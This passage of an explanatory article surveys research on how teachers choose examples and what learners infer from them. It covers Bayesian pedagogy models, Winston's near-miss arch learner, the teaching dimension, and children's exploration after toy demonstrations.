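This explanation is plausible, but the researchers made the change after seeing the results, and the match is only qualitative. Their model also chooses a set of examples to show all at once, so it can't explain why teachers save the borderline cases for last.

### One necklace for three patterns

In the experiments so far, teachers picked examples from those available. In *Teaching Recombinable Motifs Through Simple Examples*, Ham, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked 151 people to make their own examples. Participants played artisans visiting 18 villages, each with three favourite motifs of two or three beads. For each village, they strung one ten-bead necklace in two colours that contained all three motifs. An apprentice would have to work out the motifs from that necklace alone, and the artisans could earn a bonus if apprentices learned well.

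There are 1,024 possible necklaces and 220 possible sets of motifs, so most necklaces are ambiguous. If 0 and 1 stand for the two colours, a village might like the motifs 000, 11 and 001. The necklaces 0000000111 and 0001100011 both include all three, but Ham and colleagues count 13 wrong sets of motifs that could have produced the first and 46 that could have produced the second. A pedagogical teacher therefore prefers the first.

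The pedagogical model fitted the participants' necklaces better than strong sampling did. The researchers also checked whether people made simpler necklaces than random choice would, using an approximation of algorithmic complexity, which is the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given sequence. On average, people's necklaces scored 0.57 points lower than those from strong sampling. The pedagogical model's necklaces scored 0.24 points lower, although nothing in the model rewards simplicity. It is more likely to choose necklaces with fewer possible readings, which also tend to be simpler.

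The model thus accounts for less than half of the difference between people's necklaces and random ones. For a village that liked 00, 100 and 101, people were more likely to make 0010010100, while the model ranked 1000000101 higher. The first necklace spells out the three motifs in order from the left, with nothing in between. When Ham and colleagues added a preference for this kind of layout, the model fitted better than any other they compared. A penalty for complexity didn't fully close the gap. People apparently expected learners to read a necklace from left to right, like text, and the standard model can't represent that expectation.

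A second experiment tested how well people learned from the necklaces. The researchers gave 295 new participants a mixture of necklaces made by people, by the pedagogical model and by strong sampling, without telling them which was which. Learners identified the most motifs from people's necklaces and the fewest from the strong-sampling ones. They then had to make two new necklaces that would sell in the same village. For this task, people's necklaces were significantly more helpful than the strong-sampling ones, but the pedagogical model's were not. Learners also did better with simpler necklaces in general.

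Unlike the experiment with lines, which changed the story but not the examples, this one changed only the examples. It shows that well-chosen examples help learners, but not that learners thought about why the teacher chose them. In fact, a simulated learner that assumed strong sampling correctly identified an average of 1.17 motifs out of three, slightly more than people's 0.99. Inattention may partly explain people's lower score, because in 30% of trials they reported motifs that didn't fit the necklace in front of them.

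### Could simpler rules explain the choices?

Shafto and colleagues kept α at 1 instead of adjusting it to match the data, which counts in the model's favour. But this also means their results don't measure how strongly real teachers favour the best examples. Ham and colleagues fitted α separately for each teacher, and the pedagogical model still beat strong sampling after a statistical penalty for the extra flexibility.

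Even a fitted α is hard to interpret. A teacher of "red things" who reasons for two rounds with α at 1 shows the red plate 7/8 of the time. A teacher who reasons for only one round does the same if α is about 1.4. Someone who saw only these choices couldn't tell whether the teacher had reasoned further or had a stronger preference for clear examples.

The experimenters also supplied the hypotheses. Participants in the first game knew that the answer was a rectangle, and those in the third rated a list of 12 causal structures. This is a sensible way to study the inference by itself, but it leaves out how people come up with hypotheses. For the lines, the researchers built the model's list of categories from the possible sets of three examples, and gave each category half the standard deviation of the corresponding set. The model's preference for short and long lines may be partly due to that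 decision.

A teacher could also choose well without considering what anyone else believes. Someone teaching "red things" could follow the rule "show the object that fits the fewest concepts", which always selects the red plate. In the rectangle game, habit may have made marking two corners the obvious choice, whether or not the teacher thought about how a learner would interpret them. Many computer programs have people draw a rectangle by dragging from one corner to the opposite one, and learners in the game gave their answers with the same movement.

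In *What Makes a Good Example?*, Qiu, Leong and LaTourrette (2026) showed 24 adults invented species whose members varied gradually from one extreme form to another, and asked them to choose one, two or three members to teach someone else the species. When choosing one, participants picked the midpoint most often (26% of trials), followed by the two extremes (12.5% each). When choosing two, they most often picked both extremes, and when choosing three, both extremes and the midpoint, much like the short, medium and long lines.

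Qiu and colleagues compared these choices with several rules for picking a small sample from a larger set, using neural networks to measure how similar the pictures were. One rule picks the most typical members, and another picks those that differ most from each other. A third picks examples so that every member of the species is similar to at least one of them. The third rule, alone or combined with the second, matched people best. In the three-choice condition, the combined rule picked the set that people chose most often. None of these rules refers to a learner's beliefs, so picking a short, a medium and a long line is weak evidence that teachers reason about learners.

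The necklaces are better evidence, because Ham and colleagues tested such rules directly. A rule that favoured simple necklaces fitted worse than the pedagogical model, and a rule that only laid out the motifs from left to right fitted worse than a model that combined that layout with pedagogical reasoning. *Do Large Language Models Mentalize When They Teach?* (2026) makes similar comparisons for language models, taking its rival models from a study of human teachers.

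How well the pedagogical model fits may also depend on the task. Stanciu (2022), in *The Feasibility of Human Teaching by Sampling and the Challenges of Learning*, repeated the line-length task with new teachers. In a second task, people sorted pictures along a scale such as loudness and taught someone where the boundary between loud and quiet things lay. The tasks differed in how close teachers came to the best possible choices, which Stanciu attributes to how abstract the tasks were and how complex the pictures were. Stanciu concludes that such models can describe good teaching in limited settings but are unlikely to match what people do on the spot without substantial changes.

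In two further experiments in the thesis, participants taught better if they had first learned by choosing their own examples. In the rectangle and causal games, teaching first also seemed to make people better learners, so experience in either role may help with the other.

Some ordinary teaching doesn't fit the standard model of teaching. Science teachers often start with Bohr's model of the atom or Newton's mechanics, knowing that neither is quite accurate. A teacher in the standard model never does this, because an example that contradicts the concept would make the learner rule the concept out. A conference abstract, *Talk at CogSci 2026* (2026), proposes that such teachers are allowing for limits on how learners can revise their beliefs. If so, the best example is the one that brings the learner closest to the full concept, and a simplified version may do that better than an accurate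 one.

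## How do near misses and contrasts show which features matter?

A teacher can also show something that doesn't belong. Suppose the person puts the red cup on the shelf, then holds up the blue cup and says "not this one". The two cups differ only in colour, so colour must matter. The blue cup is a near miss, a negative example that differs from a positive one in a single relevant respect.

In 1970, Patrick Winston built a computer program at MIT that relied on near misses, and he published the work in 1975. The program learned to recognise simple structures, such as arches, made of children's blocks from a handful of pictures.

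### Learning what an arch is

Minsky and Papert (1971), in *Progress Report on Artificial Intelligence*, describe how the program learned "arch" from four pictures. The first showed two upright bricks with a third lying across them. The program converted this picture into a network, with a node for each block and a labelled link for each relation, such as one block supporting another. The network recorded only how the blocks were related, so two arches that looked different could have the same network.

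This network became the program's first description of an arch, but it didn't mark which relations mattered. For each new picture, the program built another network and listed how it differed from the current description. It then used the teacher's label, "arch" or "not an arch", to decide how to handle the differences.

In the next picture, the two uprights touched, and the teacher said this was not an arch. The program added a rule that the uprights must not touch. In another picture, the uprights did not support the top brick. This was not an arch either, so the program changed "supports" to "must support". The last picture was an arch with a wedge on top instead of a brick. The program loosened its description, replacing "brick" with the smallest class it knew that contained both shapes, which was "prism". If the teacher had used a pyramid, the smallest class would have been "object".

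Winston goes through the same example in a lecture at MIT. He removes the supports before pushing the uprights together, and the program reaches the same two rules. He also varies the colour of the top, which is white in the first arch. After an arch with a red top, the program allows red or white. After a blue one, it allows any colour if red, white and blue are the only colours in its world.

The program learns something definite each time because only one difference could explain the verdict. If the top had come off and the uprights had moved together in the same picture, either change could have been the reason, and the program would have had to rank the differences by importance. Minsky and Papert thought that support and contact should rank above colour and shape for building blocks, but that other subjects might need a different ranking. They also warned that pictures shown in the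 wrong order could mislead the program so badly that the teacher might have to start again.

Even in the arch lesson, the program goes slightly beyond the evidence. Removing the supports breaks two relations, one for each upright, and Winston counts this as one kind of difference. The picture shows only that an arch needs at least one of these relations. The program correctly concludes that it needs both, but to prove this, a learner would also have to see a top brick balanced on a single upright.

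### One difference or several

In the red cup example, the robot has seen the red cup go on the shelf and is considering "red things", "cups" and "red cups". If the person says that the blue plate doesn't belong, the robot learns nothing, because all three hypotheses already exclude it. If the person says that the blue cup doesn't belong, the robot can rule out "cups". If the person adds that the red plate doesn't belong, the robot can also rule out "red things", which leaves only "red cups".

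After seeing the red cup and the blue cup, a robot that only crosses off contradicted hypotheses assigns a probability of 1/2 each to "red things" and "red cups". A pragmatic learner can slightly favour "red cups", because a teacher of "red things" could have ruled out "red cups" by showing that the red plate belongs. If the teacher could have labelled any two of the four objects and expected a learner who assumes weak sampling, one round of reasoning with α = 1 raises the probability of "red cups" to 13/23, or about 0.57.

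With this short list of hypotheses, the two negative examples would be enough without the red cup, because only "red cups" fits if neither the red plate nor the blue cup belongs. But if "blue plates" were also on the list, it would fit equally well. The positive example gives the robot something to compare each negative example with.

A negative example quickly becomes less informative as the number of differences grows. The photograph of the finished shelf has ten yes-or-no features, so there are 1,024 combinations of features that the person might care about. If the person rejects another photograph that differs in *k* features, the robot learns that at least one of those *k* features matters. This rules out only the combinations that include none of them, which are one in 2^*k* of the total. In the table, all combinations start out equally likely.

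| Features changed in the rejected photograph | Share of combinations ruled out | Probability that a given changed feature matters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 2/3 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 4/7 |
| 10 | 1/1,024 | 0.5005 |

A photograph that differs in every feature is therefore almost useless as a negative example. Only ten of the 1,023 other possible photographs differ from the original in a single feature, so a near miss is unlikely to turn up by chance, and someone usually has to make one on purpose.

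The same problem arises when a robot learns a reward function from comparisons. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of features, the robot's initial uncertainty about each weight follows the same bell curve centered on zero, and the person making the comparisons never makes mistakes. If the person prefers a red cup to a blue cup, the weight on redness must be positive. If the person prefers the red cup to a blue plate, only the sum of the weights on redness and being a cup must be positive, so the probability that redness has a positive weight is 75%. If the two options differ in ten features, that probability is about 60%.

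A comparison that changes only one feature can show which option a person prefers, but not how heavily they weigh that feature against others. A robot that knows a person prefers red to blue and cups to plates can't tell whether they would prefer a red plate or a blue cup. To learn that, it needs a comparison in which both features change.

### Four photographs

Changing the features one at a time would take ten photographs after the first. A teacher who already knows the rule can use far fewer by changing all the irrelevant features at once.

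Suppose the person wants the cup on the left with its handle towards the wall, and doesn't care about the lamp or the other seven features. The robot assumes the rule is a conjunction, a list of requirements that must all hold. Each of the ten features can be required one way, required the other way or ignored. That gives 3^10, or 59,049, possible rules, and four photographs are enough to find the right one.

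| Photograph | Acceptable? | Rules that still fit |
|---|---|---|
| Cup on the left, handle towards the wall, lamp on | Yes | 1,024 |
| Cup and handle as before, all eight other features reversed | Yes | 4 |
| Original photograph, but with the cup on the right | No | 2 |
| Original photograph, but with the handle turned away from the wall | No | 1 |

After the original photograph, the other positive example eliminates most of the remaining rules, cutting the list from 1,024 to four. Positive examples are most useful here when they differ from each other as much as possible, while negative examples are most useful when they differ as little as possible from a positive one. The second positive example also shows that the lamp doesn't matter. Three photographs from the same evening had raised the probability that it does to 8/9, but one acceptable photograph with the lamp off reduces that probability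 to zero.

In general, if the rule requires *r* of *n* features, the teacher needs two positive examples that agree only on those *r* features, plus *r* near misses that each change a different one of them. The total is *r* + 2, regardless of *n*, unless every feature matters. A rule with two requirements therefore takes four examples whether there are ten features or a thousand.

The rule can't require any feature on which the two positive examples differ, because it would then exclude one of them. Each near miss changes only one of the features they share and makes an acceptable case unacceptable, so the rule must require that feature.

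No shorter list would work. If the teacher gave only one positive example, the robot could suppose that every detail of it was required, which would also fit all the negative examples. The teacher therefore needs two positive examples whenever at least one feature is irrelevant. Each negative example must violate at least one requirement. If there were fewer than *r* negative examples, the robot could keep one violated requirement for each and drop the rest. That rule would have fewer requirements than the true one but would still accept every positive example and reject every negative one, so the robot couldn't tell the two rules apart.

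When every feature matters, there are no irrelevant features to vary, so one positive example is enough and the total is *n* + 1. If colour and kind of object are the only features, the three examples for "red cups" are the red cup, the blue cup and the red plate.

A learner without a teacher would usually need many more examples. After the original photograph, a robot could try other arrangements and ask whether each was acceptable. In the worst case, each answer would rule out no more than half of the remaining rules, so narrowing 1,024 rules to one would take at least ten questions, compared with the teacher's three further photographs. Minsky and Papert make a similar point about a child who builds an arch for a toy car to drive through. By playing, the child might discover that the car can't pass when the uprights touch, and so learn much the same description as Winston's program. But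 the child would be unlikely to learn it in only four attempts.

### How many examples a teacher needs

The *r* + 2 result comes from Goldman and Kearns's *On the Complexity of Teaching* (1992), which became a journal article in 1995. To measure how hard different kinds of concept are to teach, they used what they called the teaching dimension. Each concept in a class has a shortest list of labelled examples that rules out every other concept in the class. The teaching dimension is the length of the longest of these lists, which is the number of examples a good teacher needs for the hardest concept.

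The teaching dimension for conjunctions of ten features is 11, because the teacher needs 11 examples when nine or ten of the features matter. When exactly two matter, the teacher needs four. Goldman and Kearns also calculated the dimension for several other classes, including boxes in *d* dimensions, which take 2 + 2*d* examples. The rectangle game takes six points because *d* is 2.

A related quantity, the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, governs how many random examples a learner needs to become approximately right. It is the size of the largest set of objects that the concepts in a class can label in every possible way. The two quantities can differ greatly.

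For example, suppose there are 100 objects on the table, and the rule is either "everything belongs" or "everything belongs except one particular object." To teach "everything except the vase", the teacher only has to show that the vase doesn't belong. To teach "everything belongs", the teacher has to show all 100 objects, because any object left out could be the exception. The teaching dimension is therefore 100, but the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension is only 1. A learner who guessed "everything belongs" would be wrong about one object at most, which is good enough if the learner only has to be approximately right, but not if the learner has to be exactly right.

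The number of examples a teacher needs can also be smaller than the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension. If each of 1,024 concepts includes one object that no other concept includes, a teacher needs only one example to identify any of them. If each concept also includes a different subset of ten other objects, the dimension is 10.

In the case of the 100 objects, the concept "everything belongs" causes all the difficulty. Without it, the teaching dimension would be 1. Goldman and Kearns prove that this happens whenever the teaching dimension is as high as it can be, which is one less than the number of concepts. They suggest that a teacher of such a concept could first teach a different one and then, if possible, list the cases where the two disagree. A science teacher does something similar by starting with a simplified model of the atom and correcting it later.

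Finding the shortest list of examples can be hard even for a teacher who knows the concept perfectly. Each example rules out some rival concepts, and the teacher wants the fewest examples that together rule out all of them. Computer scientists call this the set cover problem, and no known method solves every large case quickly. A simple approach is to keep choosing the example that rules out the most remaining rivals. This list is longer than the shortest possible one by at most a logarithmic factor.

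Conjunctions, which join features only with "and", are unusually easy to teach. Some other concepts need many examples however well the teacher chooses them. Servedio (2001), in *On the Limits of Efficient Teachability*, showed that for rules that combine features freely with "and" and "or", the number of examples needed can grow exponentially with the size of the problem.

Simple rules of this kind remain manageable. Suppose the shelf is for things that have a handle and a lid, or that are made of glass and marked fragile. The person can teach each alternative separately, with one object that has only those two features and two near misses that each lack one of them, six examples in total. But the robot has to know in advance that there are only two alternatives. Otherwise, it could always suspect that some untested kind of object also belonged. Goldman and Kearns point out that a teacher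 can force a learner to add another alternative but cannot show that there are no more.

### What a cooperative learner can add

Goldman and Kearns require the examples to work for any learner who chooses a concept that fits the examples. Without this condition, the teacher and the learner could agree on a code, such as one in which the colour of the first object gave the concept's number on a list, and we would learn little about teaching from the teaching dimension.

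Goldman and Kearns's condition also excludes some sensible reasoning. A robot that assumes the teacher varied everything irrelevant could conclude that the position of the cup and its handle both matter, because the two acceptable photographs have nothing else in common. It would need two examples instead of four, and would still need only two if ten features out of a thousand mattered. But the two photographs don't satisfy the condition, because four rules fit them.

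Even strong sampling somewhat supports this conclusion. It gives the rule with both requirements a probability of 16/25, or 64%. The rules with only one requirement have 16% each, and the rule with neither has 4%.

Computer scientists have since developed models that allow more cooperation between teacher and learner. *On a Combinatorial Problem Arising in Machine Teaching* (2024) lists several, including recursive teaching, and cites Shafto and colleagues' work as an application of machine teaching to pedagogy.

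How much a learner gains from assuming that the teacher is cooperative depends on how carefully it assumes the teacher chooses examples. In the 100-object case, a robot that sees one object go on the shelf gives "everything belongs" a probability of 1% under weak sampling. One round of pedagogical reasoning with α at 1 raises this to only about 2%. If the robot believes that the teacher always picks the best example, it can be certain, because a teacher who had an exception in mind would have shown it.

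### Which differences the learner notices

All these calculations assume that the robot represents every relevant feature. Suppose the person accepts a clean red cup and rejects a dirty one. If the robot cannot represent dirt, it sees two identical cups with opposite labels, which no rule on its list can explain. It might treat one label as a mistake, or it might notice that the dirty cup is a slightly darker red and conclude that the shelf is for bright red things.

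The learner's existing concepts also affect how far it generalises from a positive example. Winston's program learned "column" from six pictures, three of columns and three of other structures. The last picture showed a column of four blocks, while the program's description specified three. Its smallest class containing both three and four was "integer", so it generalised the description to allow any number of blocks. Minsky and Papert note that a program with a concept of "small integer" could have used that instead.

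A near miss also needs to differ in only one way that the learner can notice. If somebody switches off the lamp while turning the cup's handle, the rejected photograph differs in two features, and the probability that the handle matters is only 2/3. The person may not notice the problem, because they know the lamp is irrelevant and may not remember touching it. Other features are hard to change separately. A glass cup and a plastic cup differ in weight as well as material, so a robot that sees the person reject the plastic one can't tell which mattered. This does no harm while all the heavy cups are glass, but the robot may make mistakes once it encounters a heavy plastic cup.

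The change also has to be large enough to notice. Avrahami and colleagues found that learners did worse with sequences that emphasised the border between categories, where small differences were easy to miss. A good near miss for people should therefore change only one feature, but by a lot.

Showing negative examples can also cause damage. The person can safely hold up a blue cup, but showing that a glass must not go near the edge might mean breaking one. Extra positive examples can sometimes take the place of near misses. If the robot assumes strong sampling, and the acceptable photographs have only the position of the cup and its handle in common, its confidence that both matter rises from 64% after two photographs to 79% after three, 89% after four and over 99% after eight. Under weak sampling, no number of acceptable photographs would distinguish the four remaining rules, and the person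 would have to show at least two unacceptable ones.

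## What do children infer from a demonstration, and from what a teacher leaves out?

A teacher can also rule out interpretations without showing a negative example. Suppose the person can put one or two objects on the shelf, places the red cup there and stops. Someone teaching "red things" would probably have added the red plate, and someone teaching "cups" the blue cup. If the robot starts from weak sampling and reasons for one round with α at 1, its belief in "red cups" rises to 7/9. If the person could show only one object, it would rise to only 2/3, because stopping would carry no information.

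Developmental psychologists study this inference from omission with toys. Suppose a toy has a tube and a button, and each has a 50% chance of working. If somebody accidentally makes the tube squeak, a child learns nothing about the button, and its probability of working stays at 50%. But if a teacher who knows the toy makes the tube squeak and then hands the toy over, the child can reason that a helpful teacher would have shown the button too if it worked. In one round of the same calculation, a teacher who knows that both parts work shows both half the time and only the tube a quarter of the time, while a teacher who knows that only the tube works always shows the tube. The probability that the button works therefore falls to 20%.

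An interrupted lesson should have a weaker effect. If both parts worked and the teacher was equally likely to start with either, the tube would have come first only half the time. The probability that the button works is then 1/3.

The size of the drop also depends on how common working parts are. If each part had a 10% chance of doing something, the accident would leave the button's chance at 10% and the lesson would cut it to just under 1%. A child might ignore the button in both cases, so experimenters also need to know how children play with a toy when nobody has shown them anything.

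### The squeaking tube

In *The Double-edged Sword of Pedagogy*, Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues (2011) built a toy with four hard-to-spot functions from coloured plastic pipes. Pulling a yellow tube out of a purple one made a squeak. A button hidden in one end of a blue tube lit up the other end, a yellow pad played notes, and two black tubes contained mirrors that showed children their faces reversed.

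The researchers tested 85 children between four and six at a science museum. In the pedagogical condition, the experimenter said she would show the child how her toy worked, then made it squeak twice. In the interrupted condition, she did the same but then remembered something she had to write down. In the naive condition, she said she had just found the toy, made it squeak as if by accident, acted surprised and did it again. In the baseline condition, she only drew the child's attention to the toy. She then invited every child to play and see if they could figure out how it worked.

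| Condition | Children | Time playing | Kinds of action tried | Share of time on the squeaker | Other functions found (out of 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedagogical | 25 | 119 s | 4.00 | 68% | 0.72 |
| Interrupted | 20 | 180 s | 5.30 | 53% | 1.30 |
| Naive | 20 | 133 s | 5.90 | 38% | 1.20 |
| Baseline | 20 | 206 s | 6.15 | – | 1.15 |

Children who had received the full lesson explored less on every measure. They tried fewer kinds of action even in the first minute, so stopping sooner does not fully explain the difference. The interrupted group fell between the pedagogical and naive groups in how many kinds of action they tried and how long they spent on the squeaker, as the calculation suggests, but not in how many functions they found.

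The differences were statistically significant, but the test compared the pedagogical group with the average of the other groups. It doesn't show that the pedagogical group differed from each of them, and the pedagogical group's playing time was close to the naive group's.

Counting the squeak, these children ended up knowing about 1.7 of the four functions, compared with 2.3 in the interrupted group. They knew less because the experimenter had deliberately kept three functions back. If a teacher had shown them all four, they would have known more than any of the groups did. Bonawitz and colleagues conclude that the value of instruction depends on how much the teacher knows and how likely children are to discover things by themselves. Even a teacher who knows all four functions can't rule out that a child would have discovered something nobody has noticed yet.

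In the second experiment, 64 more children saw the experimenter make the same toy squeak. She taught some of them directly. The others watched from about two metres away while she taught another child, taught the watching child's parent, or played with the toy and said aloud that she liked to make it squeak.

A teacher chooses examples to suit a particular learner. A child who overhears another child's lesson can assume that they both know about equally little, so the teacher would have taught either of them much the same thing. But a teacher might leave the other functions out of a lesson for a parent because the parent already knows about them or doesn't care about them.

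The children behaved accordingly. Children the experimenter taught directly found an average of 0.50 of the other three functions, and those who overheard her teaching another child found 0.75. The average was 1.31 when she taught the parent and 1.00 when she played for her own enjoyment. Bonawitz and colleagues can't entirely rule out that children paid less attention when she was talking to their parent, but they point out that children were equally likely to learn about the squeak whether they overheard a lesson for a child or for a parent.

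### What the toy does, or what the child may do with it

A child who sticks to the squeaker may have concluded that the toy does nothing else, that squeaking is the most interesting thing it does, or that squeaking is the only thing the adult allows. Shneidman, Gweon and colleagues (2016) note in *Learning From Others and Spontaneous Exploration* that the Bayesian model is compatible with all three conclusions. In each case, the child assumes that the teacher has shown everything that matters.

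Shneidman and colleagues repeated the first experiment with 77 two-year-olds in the United States, using a felt pyramid that was easier for small hands. Children who received a full lesson spent 66% of their time on the part that beeped, compared with 48% after an interrupted lesson and 47% after an apparent accident. They also tried fewer kinds of action than the other groups, including a baseline group tested several years later. Total playing time didn't differ significantly. The narrowing of play therefore appears by about age two, before most children have been to school, but the experiment can't show which of the possible conclusions the children drew.

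*Pedagogy Does Not Necessarily Constrain Exploration* (Zsoldos and Király, 2025) tested 148 children in Hungary, aged four to six, with another new toy, which squeaked, lit up, pulled a ladybird up a tube and showed a turtle through a periscope. Children who saw a full demonstration of one function tried 4.4 kinds of action on average, compared with 6.2 after an interrupted demonstration. They also found fewer of the other functions (0.72 compared with 1.34). They found significantly fewer than the baseline group (p = 0.010), but the planned comparison with the other experimental groups narrowly missed the researchers' stricter threshold of 0.025 (p = 0.044). The study therefore replicated the original effect on how children play fairly well, and the effect on what they discover less well.

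Zsoldos and Király also let some children play until they found a function on their own. The experimenter then took the toy away, said "Super! This is how this toy can be played with!" and gave it back. These children spent 53% of their time on the function they had found, about the same as the taught children, who spent 52% on the one they had seen. But they tried 5.8 kinds of action and found 1.09 other functions, neither significantly different from the baseline.

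Zsoldos and Király take this to mean that teaching and exploration can complement each other. The result also fits the Bayesian account, because the child had found the function without the adult's help. An adult who comments on a child's discovery hasn't chosen it from everything the toy can do, so the child has little reason to conclude that the toy does nothing else.

There are two reasons for caution. The researchers replaced ten children who wouldn't or couldn't find a function during the first stage, so the remaining children in those groups may have been keener explorers than average. When they pooled the children who saw a demonstration with those who found a function themselves, children still tried fewer kinds of action when the adult's comments were pedagogical (5.1 compared with 6.1).

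Teachers may be able to avoid the problem by asking questions. *Optimizing adult guidance to facilitate children's learning*, a review chapter, describes work in which adults turned their instructions into "pedagogical questions", which seemed to convey the information without discouraging children from exploring further. A question such as "What does this button do?" directs attention to the button without suggesting that the adult has finished showing how the toy works.

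### Sins of omission

If children expect teachers to show everything that matters, they should think less of a teacher who doesn't. *Sins of omission* (Gweon, Pelton and colleagues, 2014) tested this with six- and seven-year-olds. The children first discovered everything a toy did, then watched a puppet teach somebody else about it. The puppet always demonstrated one function. For some children, the toy had only that function, and for others it had three more.

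The demonstrations were identical, but children who knew about the extra functions gave the teacher much lower ratings (Cohen's *d* = 1.1). In a second experiment, six-year-olds watched a puppet teach someone else either all of a toy's functions or only some of them. The puppet then demonstrated one function of a new toy. The children explored the new toy more broadly if the puppet had left out functions before.

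These results help explain why children played so narrowly in the earlier experiments. A child who thought the puppet was only giving permission to use one part would have had no reason to object when it left out the other functions. At least by age six, children seem to treat a demonstration as information about what the toy does.

Younger children have more trouble. In *Order Matters*, Gweon and Asaba (2018) showed children videos of two puppets, each demonstrating one function of a different toy. One toy had one function and the other had four. The children rated each puppet's helpfulness from 0 to 20.

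| Age | Teacher rated first | Rating of the complete teacher | Rating of the incomplete teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6–7 | Complete | 14.8 | 7.9 |
| 6–7 | Incomplete | 15.9 | 8.6 |
| 5 | Complete | 16.3 | 10.3 |
| 5 | Incomplete | 15.0 | 15.9 |
| 4 | Complete | 17.6 | 11.6 |
| 4 | Incomplete | 16.8 | 15.0 |

The 28 older children gave lower ratings to the puppet teacher who left information out, regardless of which teacher they saw first. The 64 younger children did so only if they had already seen the teacher who left nothing out. Gweon and Asaba suggest that four- and five-year-olds have difficulty imagining what a better teacher would have done without seeing an example.

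Twelve children who began by rating a puppet that called a ball a cup gave it an average of only 9.6, which suggests that young children aren't simply generous to whoever they rate first. Practice at rating a good teacher wasn't enough to change their ratings either. Another 18 children first rated a puppet that named objects correctly, and they still failed to mark down the incomplete teacher. When 32 four-year-olds saw both toy teachers and only had to choose the better one, 23 chose the complete teacher, which is better than chance (p = 0.02).

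The order effect seems reasonably secure. In the main experiment with younger children, the researchers kept 64 children and excluded 34 who did not rate a puppet that used the right names above one that used the wrong names. That is a large share to exclude, but including them gave the same pattern.

Children of this age have the same difficulty with language. Gweon and Asaba cite several studies in which children under six accepted statements such as "the boy ate some cookies" when he had eaten them all. Yet three-year-olds in a version of the game with the faces correctly took "a friend with glasses" to mean the one without a hat. Children can apparently infer meaning from what a speaker leaves out well before they can criticise a speaker for leaving out too much. Criticising a demonstration is harder because they have to think of the one the teacher should have given, whereas interpreting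 it only requires them to assume that the teacher is doing a good job.

The children in these experiments also had the advantage of already knowing what the toy did. Bernard, Depierreux and Mascaro (2026), in *The Quantity‐Competence Presumption*, point out that a learner normally can't compare a lesson with the truth. In one of their studies, 159 children between four and eleven judged that speakers who gave more information also knew more. This is a sensible guess about a stranger, but a child can't use it to tell that a confident teacher has withheld three of the toy's functions.

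### Steps that do nothing

A helpful teacher also leaves out steps that don't matter, so a child who watches a longer demonstration can infer that every step is necessary, even one that looks pointless. In the same way, an onlooker could tell from Bob's lesson that his box probably needed both buttons.

In *Children's imitation of causal action sequences is influenced by statistical and pedagogical evidence* (Buchsbaum, Gopnik and colleagues, 2011), preschool children watched an adult repeatedly perform short sequences of actions on a toy, some of which produced an effect. By comparing the sequences, a child could work out that only part of a successful one might be necessary. In the first experiment, some children immediately performed a shorter sequence that they had never seen anyone perform by itself.

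In the second experiment, the adult claimed either to know how the toy worked and be teaching the child, or to have no idea how it worked. The actions and their effects were the same in both cases, but children copied the whole sequence more often when the adult claimed to be teaching. A teacher who knew the toy would have left out any useless step, which an adult who didn't know it might include by chance.

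Psychologists call the copying of unnecessary steps overimitation. It may be a reasonable response to a teacher who seems to know better, even though it often looks like a failure to understand cause and effect. Copying may also have a social purpose. *A Diverse and Flexible Teaching Toolkit Facilitates the Human Capacity for Cumulative Culture* cites research in which children copied inefficient actions more faithfully after hearing "this is how we do it" than after "this is how she always does it". The first phrase suggests a custom, and a child can follow a custom without believing that every step has an effect. Researchers therefore can't tell from copying alone whether a child is inferring how an object works or how people expect them to behave.

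Demonstrations can also affect how children sort objects into kinds. In *Preschoolers use pedagogical cues to guide radical reorganization of category knowledge* (Butler and Markman, 2014), an adult revealed to preschoolers that a new kind of object was magnetic, either by accident, on purpose but without teaching, or in a demonstration for the child's benefit. Only the demonstration reliably led children to treat magnetism, instead of colour or shape, as what defined the kind.

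Children can draw general conclusions from a lesson about one object, since a teacher would have little reason to teach a fact that applied only to that object. But teaching doesn't seem to be essential for every general conclusion, because in other experiments children have inferred social rules from people who weren't teaching them.

### Signals that a lesson has begun

In the Bayesian model, the learner's conclusions depend on why someone chose an example. The psychologists Gergely Csibra and György Gergely emphasize more how an adult addresses a child. In their theory of natural pedagogy, they propose that human communication is specially suited to passing on cultural knowledge that a child could not easily work out, such as what a tool is for. Eye contact, pointing and the sing-song speech that adults use with babies act as ostensive signals, which mark what follows as intended for the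 child. According to the theory, infants respond to these signals by expecting to learn something relevant that applies beyond the present situation.

Zsoldos and Király describe one finding in its favour. When an adult turned on a lamp with their head while communicating with a child, children tended to copy the odd method. When the adult did the same thing without communicating, children tended to turn the lamp on but ignore how the adult had done it.

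*Infants' Perseverative Search Errors Are Induced by Pragmatic Misinterpretation* (Topál, Gergely and colleagues, 2008) used the theory to reinterpret a well-known mistake that infants make towards the end of their first year. An adult hides a toy in one place several times, and the infant finds it each time. The adult then hides it somewhere else in full view, but the infant often searches the first place again. Psychologists had usually blamed weak memory or poor control over a habit. Topál and colleagues found that ten-month-olds made the mistake much less often when the adult hid the toy without communicating with them. They argued that infants who make the mistake have taken the repeated hiding as a lesson about where the toy belongs.

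In a published comment, Spencer, Dineva and Smith (2009) offered a simpler explanation. They argued that eye contact and speech affect where infants look and what they remember. An infant who watches the first hiding place more closely forms a stronger habit of reaching there, and so makes more mistakes later, without inferring anything about what the adult meant. Spencer later made a similar argument about the three Dalmatians.

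*Is ostension any more than attention?*, by Szufnarowska, Rohlfing and colleagues (2014), tested whether attention could explain gaze following, which natural pedagogy associates with ostensive signals. Six-month-olds followed an adult's gaze to an object after the adult made eye contact with them. They also followed it after the adult shivered while looking down, which caught their attention but was not addressed to them. This weakens the claim that infants follow a gaze only when somebody signals an intention to communicate. The signals could still affect what infants learn about the object.

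Bonawitz and colleagues found that ostensive signals were neither sufficient nor necessary to make older children explore less. The interrupted and naive experimenters spoke directly to the child, yet children kept exploring. Children who overheard a lesson addressed to another child explored less. The researchers don't think this refutes natural pedagogy, because it is mainly a theory about infants, and four-year-olds have had time to learn that lessons can take other forms. The signals are probably useful clues that somebody is teaching, and children can disregard them when other evidence suggests otherwise.

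### Children who receive few lessons

If children learn to interpret demonstrations by being taught, those who receive little direct teaching should respond to demonstrations differently. Yucatec Maya communities in Mexico offer a useful test because adults there expect young children to learn mostly by watching. Shneidman and colleagues tested 36 children from five Maya villages and 30 from a large American city, all between two and about three and a half years old. The experimenter either showed the child what the felt pyramid did, or made it beep while talking on the phone and ignoring the child.

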